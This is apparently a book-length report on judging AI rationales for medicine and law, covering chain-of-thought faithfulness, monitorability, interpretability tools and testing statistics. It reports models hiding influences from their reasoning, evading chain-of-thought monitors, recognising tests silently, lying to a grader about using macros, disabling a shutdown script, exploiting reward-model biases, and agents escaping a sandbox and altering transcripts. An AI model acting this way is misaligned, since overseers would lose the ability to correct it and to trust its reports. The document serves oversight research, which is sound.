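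The inference can be wrong in individual cases, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. If 100 answers switch to C and ten would have done so without the clue, explanations that leave out the clue are accurate in those ten cases. A high score also covers only the planted clues, and a model that acknowledges every one may still leave out other influences on its answers.

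In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of giving models clues to an answer and checking whether their reasoning mentions the clues. Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me* that these clues included answers attributed to an expert and patterns in the position of the right answer. The clues systematically influenced the models, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* ran the experiment on two models trained to reason at length. When a clue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. People find longer explanations more convincing, so they might have trusted the unfaithful ones more.

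Training models by rewarding correct final answers made their accounts of their reasoning somewhat more accurate, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit clues for a higher score, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Results from 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions on academic subjects. Every clue pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of written clue changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly depended on the clue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rate also varied widely with the kind of clue.

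| What the clue said | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning usually mentioned clues that involved breaking rules. It was much more likely to leave out an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer, which are the influences a model would most often encounter in a hospital or court.

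These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the clues that changed its answers, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the new clues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depended on the choice of judge. When the clue was the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% under a method that accepted almost any mention of the professor, but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. So in many cases the reasoning seems to have mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the model's own conclusion.

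A model may also acknowledge harmful influences on its reasoning more readily than helpful ones. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful clues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no artificial clues planted in them. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two questions when that answer could not be right for both, and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

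All these rates concern the chain of thought, but a doctor or judge may see only the final answer and its short rationale. Young searched for words connected with the clues and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports that in 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the clue but the answer did not.

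Young describes this gap as suppression. It could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of what came before, and a keyword search cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, someone who read only the answer would not learn about the clue.

The results of a Claude Mythos Preview test that Anthropic described in April 2026 are harder to attribute to brevity. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, researchers had models take over tasks in which earlier steps had begun to undermine a research project. When Mythos Preview continued to undermine the project, its outputs were much more likely to depart from its written reasoning than those of earlier Claude models.

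### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful evidence

A child who knows her times tables can multiply 7 by 8 in her head, so any working she adds afterwards is weak evidence of how she reached 56. She probably can't multiply 4,827 by 3,916 without writing anything down, so her written working likely produced the answer.

Defenders of written reasoning make the same argument about language models. A model can copy a professor's answer without any working, so it hardly needs a chain of thought for the task in the hint experiment. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues made this case for METR in 2025. They included some clues that a model could use only after working out what the clues meant, and found that in those cases the models' reasoning almost always showed that work.

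Researchers can also test whether a model needs its reasoning by interfering with it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after such changes, which suggests they did not depend on the written reasoning. But Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. If a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning must have contributed to that answer.

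Even then, the account may be incomplete. A model might need to write out a long argument for discharging a patient, and that argument might determine the details of its advice, but the model might have argued for discharge only because of the consultant's remark.

For some tasks, developers can make part of the account faithful by design. Young describes a method from Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. If a hospital calculated doses this way, a pharmacist could read the exact steps that produced each dose. But the program would not show why the model chose a particular formula, and the method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code.

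### Monitorability

Many safety researchers want to know whether the available evidence is enough to catch a model when something goes wrong, a property they call monitorability. This requires less than a complete account of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the first model's actions, reasoning or both.

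Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model violates a hospital's safety rules in 100 of its decisions. A monitor that checks only the model's actions catches 40 of these violations, and one that also checks the model's reasoning catches 85, with no more false alarms. The reasoning is not fully faithful, since it fails to reveal 15 violations, but checking it still more than doubles the number caught.

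Monitoring a model's chain of thought looked promising at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stated that it could be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* compared leading models and found most of them fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability and better monitorability, but this would take more computing power.

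### The decline in 2026

The argument from hard tasks assumes that models need to write out their reasoning to solve them, but the newest models need to write much less.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. The model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

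AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks to estimate the task length at which Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take people, the estimate was between 15 and 40 minutes, a wide range because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

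Anthropic found a similar change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This also matters to people who don't use Mythos, because the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

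*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this will continue. It found that models with a better basic ability to predict text also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls reasoning without writing and control over writing imperfect measures of monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

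These findings do not show that the models' written reasoning is usually false. A model that could solve a problem silently may still use the reasoning it writes. OpenAI's evidence of Astra avoiding detection came largely from tests in which researchers told it to, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which is consistent with the argument from hard tasks. But if Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, many more tasks now need little written reasoning.

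Researchers had warned that this might happen. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office. A hospital choosing a model could ask for the same information.

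### What a rationale can tell a doctor or a judge

A doctor can still use an unfaithful rationale to check an answer, as with Fok and Weld's route through the maze. If a model's rationale for advising against a drug is that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, she can look up the interaction. But she should not infer that the interaction influenced the model's advice, or that the model would flag a similar one in the next patient.

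A factor's omission from a rationale is weaker evidence about its influence than a mention is, and the strength of that evidence depends on the faithfulness rate. Suppose a consultant's remark decides the model's answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the model cites the remark only when it mattered. If the model acknowledges the influence 75% of the time, 925 rationales will not cite the remark, and it will have decided 25 of those answers, or 2.7%. If the model acknowledges the influence only 25% of the time, the remark will have decided 75 of the 975 answers whose rationales don't cite it, or 7.7%. The doctor would have estimated 10% without reading any rationale, so in the second case she learns very little from the omission.

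If a doctor writes that she suspects pneumonia and asks whether the model agrees, it may agree because of her expert opinion but cite the X-ray as its reason. Asking again later in the same conversation is no better, because the model's earlier answer is then part of its input. She would get more independent advice by starting a new conversation and leaving out her own view.

A judge's reasons are part of her decision. People's explanations of their reasoning can also be inaccurate, and a judge may not know everything that influenced her. But an appeal court mainly considers whether her stated reasons support the ruling. If she checks a model's legal argument and adopts it, the argument can support her ruling regardless of how the model arrived at it.

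This defence fails when the question is whether something improper influenced the model. A bail recommendation may cite only the defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge even if the defendant's address changed the result. The defendant's lawyer would read the rationale and find nothing to challenge. Winter (2026) makes a similar argument in *Suspicious Minds*, that AI people cannot monitor undermines accountability because someone has to be able to find out what went wrong before anyone can answer for it.

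A rationale that reveals an improper influence is much more informative than one that mentions none. If the model writes that it recommended detention because of the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge has a strong reason to reject the recommendation and the court has a reason to investigate the model. The court could also look for influences that the rationales omit by using the method of the hint experiment, changing only the address in several hundred old cases and counting how many recommendations change.

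## What can be learned by examining a model's internal workings

Examining a model's internal workings might reveal influences on its recommendations that nobody thought to test for. A court can rerun old bail cases with different addresses to learn whether addresses affect a model's recommendations, but only if somebody thinks to test addresses. Examining the model might also reveal what it left out of its written reasoning, which matters more now that the newest models can do so much reasoning without writing it down.

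A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record the activations exactly, but working out what they mean is harder. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect one property in them, or train a language model to describe them in words.

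### Probes

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. The simplest probes multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the activation. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive responses, and choose the w's and b that best separate the two groups. If a new activation scores above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This takes very little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activation.

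In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes for deception on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple examples and tried them on more realistic ones, including a scenario in which the model concealed insider trading. When set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

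These are good error rates, but most alarms would still be false if deception were rare. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe does as well as it did in the study. It would catch at least 95 of the deceptive responses and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be genuine. The probe would still be useful, because the company could review about 1,100 responses instead of 100,000, but an alarm would not be proof of deception.

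Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not yet a robust defence. A probe detects whatever separates the deceptive examples in its training data from the honest ones, which may not be deception itself. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a lie detector could score very well on a test by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

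A probe can also detect information that a model does not use. Even if a probe can read a defendant's race from a model's activations, race might play no part in the model's bail recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to alter that information in the activations and see whether the recommendation changed.

### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only the property its makers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a method that does not require choosing a property in advance. An autoencoder compresses data and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which in this method is ordinary text.

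The method uses three copies of a model. One is the model under study, which stays unchanged. Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers feed the first copy some text and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes a description of it, a few short paragraphs long.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
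4. The researchers measure the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one.

The difference is the sum of the squared gaps between the original and rebuilt numbers. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

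share explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the share explained is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, because a language model has never received an activation as input in this way. The researchers therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise texts by imagining what a model reading each one would be processing, and first trained both copies on these summaries. This training alone usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

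### Whether the descriptions are true

The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which an ordinary phrase carries information that a reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

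False details in the descriptions are a bigger problem. In one case, the model had read about Korean historical records, and the description of its activation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A description with the right topic and a wrong detail can still help rebuild most of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

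Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing comparable for a claim about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer what a model would probably be thinking at that point and report that, even if the activation doesn't contain it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked some descriptions by other methods. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description indicated that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as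 intended. This suggests that the description captured only part of what affected the output.

In a second experiment, similar to the hint experiment, the model's instructions contained a clue that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

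The descriptions also helped researchers find a mistake in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples. Finding them is strong confirmation because the training data is independent of the tool.

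### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

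The researchers then looked for similar signs in 16 evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript if the description of at least one token showed suspicion of a test. Another model graded the descriptions, and two of the researchers, who graded 186 descriptions by hand, agreed with its grades 97% of the time.

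By this measure, the model showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never stated any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and in 26% from a well-known set of programming problems. The figure was below 1% for real conversations with users.

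Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of its suspicion that it was being tested moved in the expected direction. When they altered the activations to make the model treat a situation more or less like a test, the measured suspicion rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured suspicion never rose and often fell, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

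These checks support the claim that the tool can detect unstated suspicion, but not the exact percentages. If the researchers had sampled 500 tokens from each transcript instead of 50, more transcripts would probably have counted. The tool can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, the model stated its suspicion more often than the tool detected it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those statements did not mention a test.

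The finding gives a hospital reason to put less weight on good behaviour in such tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

The tool has also revealed an apparent attempt to mislead. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading the grader, but its written output did not. Someone who knew the instruction could have caught the false line without the tool, but the descriptions were evidence that the line was not just a mistake.

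### Finding a hidden motive

It is easier to count what a tool misses when researchers have planted what it should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, that other researchers had given a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

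An AI agent then had to find the single motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had descriptions of the model's activations but no access to its training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions mainly helped it connect the habits to a motive, and did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. They also helped when the agent could search all of the model's training data, but not when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, because an ordinary search there quickly turned up the invented documents.

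The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found the relevant concept. When they examined a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Researchers looking for an unknown flaw would not know in advance which layer to examine.

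### Why two research teams changed their aims

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain a neural network completely, by breaking it into parts and working out what each part does. A complete explanation would come closest to satisfying people who think trust requires understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

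Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain the DeepMind team's decision partly by its experience with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few concepts from a large learned set. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress largely by how accurately the concepts could rebuild the activations. It improved this accuracy but could not tell how useful the improvement was. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built on these concepts to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not.

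The team now tests its methods on tasks where it can tell whether they have worked, and tries the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

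Nanda and colleagues also describe a case in which examining activations did help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with tests and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers did not need anything close to a full explanation of the model to do this.

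Some researchers think the change of aims is a mistake. One commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so demanding practical results may steer people away from the most important work. Nanda and colleagues reply that this might be true and that part of the field should continue basic research, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that teams that judge their work by practical scores will keep whatever raises the scores and gradually neglect understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

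The first complaint is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it. The second is too strong, since the tool led researchers to faulty training data and helped uncover a planted motive. The tool generates good leads, but someone choosing a model for a hospital should not treat it as an explanation of the model.

Lindsey, who announced the change at Anthropic, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. It does so partly because of the decline in monitorability and partly because the company increasingly has to investigate why its models have behaved badly. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

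### Nanda's argument about deception

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He is optimistic about using it to "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). As with the pneumonia network, one confirmed problem is enough to justify distrust, but to rule out deception, researchers would have to know that their tools would detect it in any form. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that models are too messy for him to see a realistic way to the robust guarantees some people want.

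The hidden-motive experiment illustrates that an audit that finds nothing can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one, and uses an audit that would detect it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Finding a motive would be conclusive, but finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 8.6%.

The developer could repeat the audit. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, 20 attempts would find a hidden motive about 96% of the time. But the attempts would probably not be independent. If the tool reads the wrong layer, or the model cannot put the relevant information into words, every attempt may fail for the same reason.

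Nanda does not think any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still wants developers to use interpretability alongside other methods. An additional check is worth having if it catches problems that the others miss. Suppose a monitor of a model's written reasoning misses 20 of 100 violations of a hospital's safety rules, and a monitor of its activations misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, only about eight violations will get past both. If the second monitor misses every violation that the first one does, all 20 will still get through.

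A monitor that reads a model's activations may miss different things than one that reads its written reasoning, because a model can leave something out of its reasoning while its activations still contain it, as happened with Opus 4.6. To keep that advantage, the developer would have to avoid training the model on the monitor's results, as Amodei noted.

### Who can see inside a model

The main obstacle for a hospital or court is access. People who use a closed model through a website or an app can see its text but not its activations. Only the developer, and outsiders to whom the developer gives access, can examine those. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can examine its activations, but needs people who know how. Some large companies are trying to build this expertise. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview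 with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI by examining its internal mechanisms.

Even official investigators may have only text to work with. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, so investigators would need something else to check the text against. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations in either group's report.

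In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. If that access includes tools for examining activations, a hospital could rely on the evaluators' findings without examining the model's internals itself.

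These findings will usually concern one behaviour in one version of a model. A developer might be able to show that faulty training data caused a strange habit and that retraining removed it. That would resolve a specific worry, but it would not show that the model's advice on drug doses is safe.

### What would make the evidence stronger

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look meaningful by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that interpretability has the same problem. Adebayo's team showed this for pixel maps, and other researchers have since used probes, sparse autoencoders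 and even methods that test for cause and effect to get plausible explanations from networks with random weights.

A developer that reports a finding about its model's internals should therefore show that the same method does not produce an equally convincing finding from a random network. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. If a developer reports that its model considers a patient's kidney function before recommending a dose, one alternative is that the model only responds to the word "kidney". The developer could compare how the model responds to notes that mention a kidney disease and to notes that only report an abnormal blood test. It could also alter the relevant activations to indicate healthier kidneys, then check that the dose changes as expected and that a random alteration of the same size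 does not have the same effect.

The tool's error rates matter as much as the model's. As UK AISI notes, many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and their limits are poorly understood. Researchers could measure a tool's error rates by preparing 200 copies of a model and giving 100 of them a hidden tendency, such as favouring one company's drugs. Investigators who did not know which copies had the tendency would then use the tool to examine them all. If they identified 90 of the 100 altered copies and wrongly flagged two of the others, finding nothing in another model would be some evidence that it had no such tendency. That evidence would be stronger if the planted tendencies varied widely and resembled ones that arise by accident, because a tool that finds one kind of flaw may miss another.

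The same investigators should also try the task without the tool, using only the model's answers and written reasoning. If they do just as well, as the DeepMind researchers did with Gemini, a hospital could ask for this simpler test, which outsiders can often repeat without the developer's help.

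## How much testing can prove about rare failures

A hospital that cannot look inside a model can still give it cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A few hundred cases will reveal a common error. But the worst errors, such as recommending a tenfold overdose, may be so rare that the model makes none during the test, and the hospital then has to decide how much their absence proves.

### The rule of three

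Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those cases at random. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very surprising, so a clean result limits how large p is likely to be. Statisticians usually set the limit where the chance of a clean result is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

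p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a model that failed on 1% of cases would pass 300 in a row only about 4.9% of the time. (This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.)

If the model fails once, the testers need the chance of at most one failure:

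(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74 / n, so one failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

Checking 300,000 drug lists at five minutes each would take a pharmacist about 12 years of full-time work. The testers must also choose the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they see a failure and keep testing until the figures look better.

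*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test questions for AI models. The largest has 2,100 questions, so a clean result on it supports a failure rate below about 1 in 700. Kaur also shows that the same clean result can be strong evidence about a common failure but almost none about a rare one. Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 trials without a failure, the chance that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

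A developer that reports a failure rate of 0% should therefore give the number of trials. The result could mean no failures in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%, or it could mean four failures in 1,000 trials, with 0.4% rounded down to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that repeated attempts at one task are not a substitute for independent trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

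### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not show that software was reliable enough for the most dangerous uses. The target in aviation, for example, is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the software at once would still take about 340 years.

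Ricky Butler and George Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered whether the testing needed could be reduced by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority vote would override any one that failed. If the failures were unrelated, two versions would almost never fail together. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and showing that their programs fail independently would take as much testing as before. The same problem arises when a hospital uses one language model to check another, since both may have been trained on much of the same text.

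Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is about

n / (n + m)

After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure is only about one half. To be confident of a much longer clean run, a person needs strong grounds before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources, such as careful development or the record of similar software, and thought none was strong enough to support the most extreme claims of reliability.

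Most uses of a language model require much less testing. In the triage example, nurses rated 2% of urgent patients too low, and a few thousand trials could show whether an assistant did better. The argument from 1993 applies when one failure would be a catastrophe, or when a model handles so many cases that even a tiny failure rate would harm many people. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that AI acting on its own in high-stakes settings needs to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate. Showing the higher figure would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

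A better test can sometimes provide more evidence than a longer one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts trying to provoke a dangerous behaviour would succeed 90% of the time with an unsafe model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test comparing failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence. But the team can estimate its success rate only by practising on models known to have the behaviour. Its whole effort also counts as one trial, even if it sends hundreds of prompts, because the experts choose each prompt based on the last answer.

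### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are representative. Suppose a model passes a test on 300 discharge letters, all for adults, but 10% of the hospital's patients are children and the model fails on 20% of their letters. Even if it never fails on an adult's letter, its overall failure rate is 2%, twice the 1% bound. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but passing all of them is weak evidence about ordinary use.

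This assumption fails when attackers choose the cases. A model that approves any payment request containing a secret phrase might fail once in a billion ordinary requests, but someone who knew the phrase could make it fail every time.

The trials must also be independent. Testers often write many questions from a few templates, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. A standard approximation is

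effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If testers write 3,000 questions, ten from each template, and ρ is 0.1, the test is worth about 1,580 independent trials. If the ten questions always pass or fail together, it is worth only 300.

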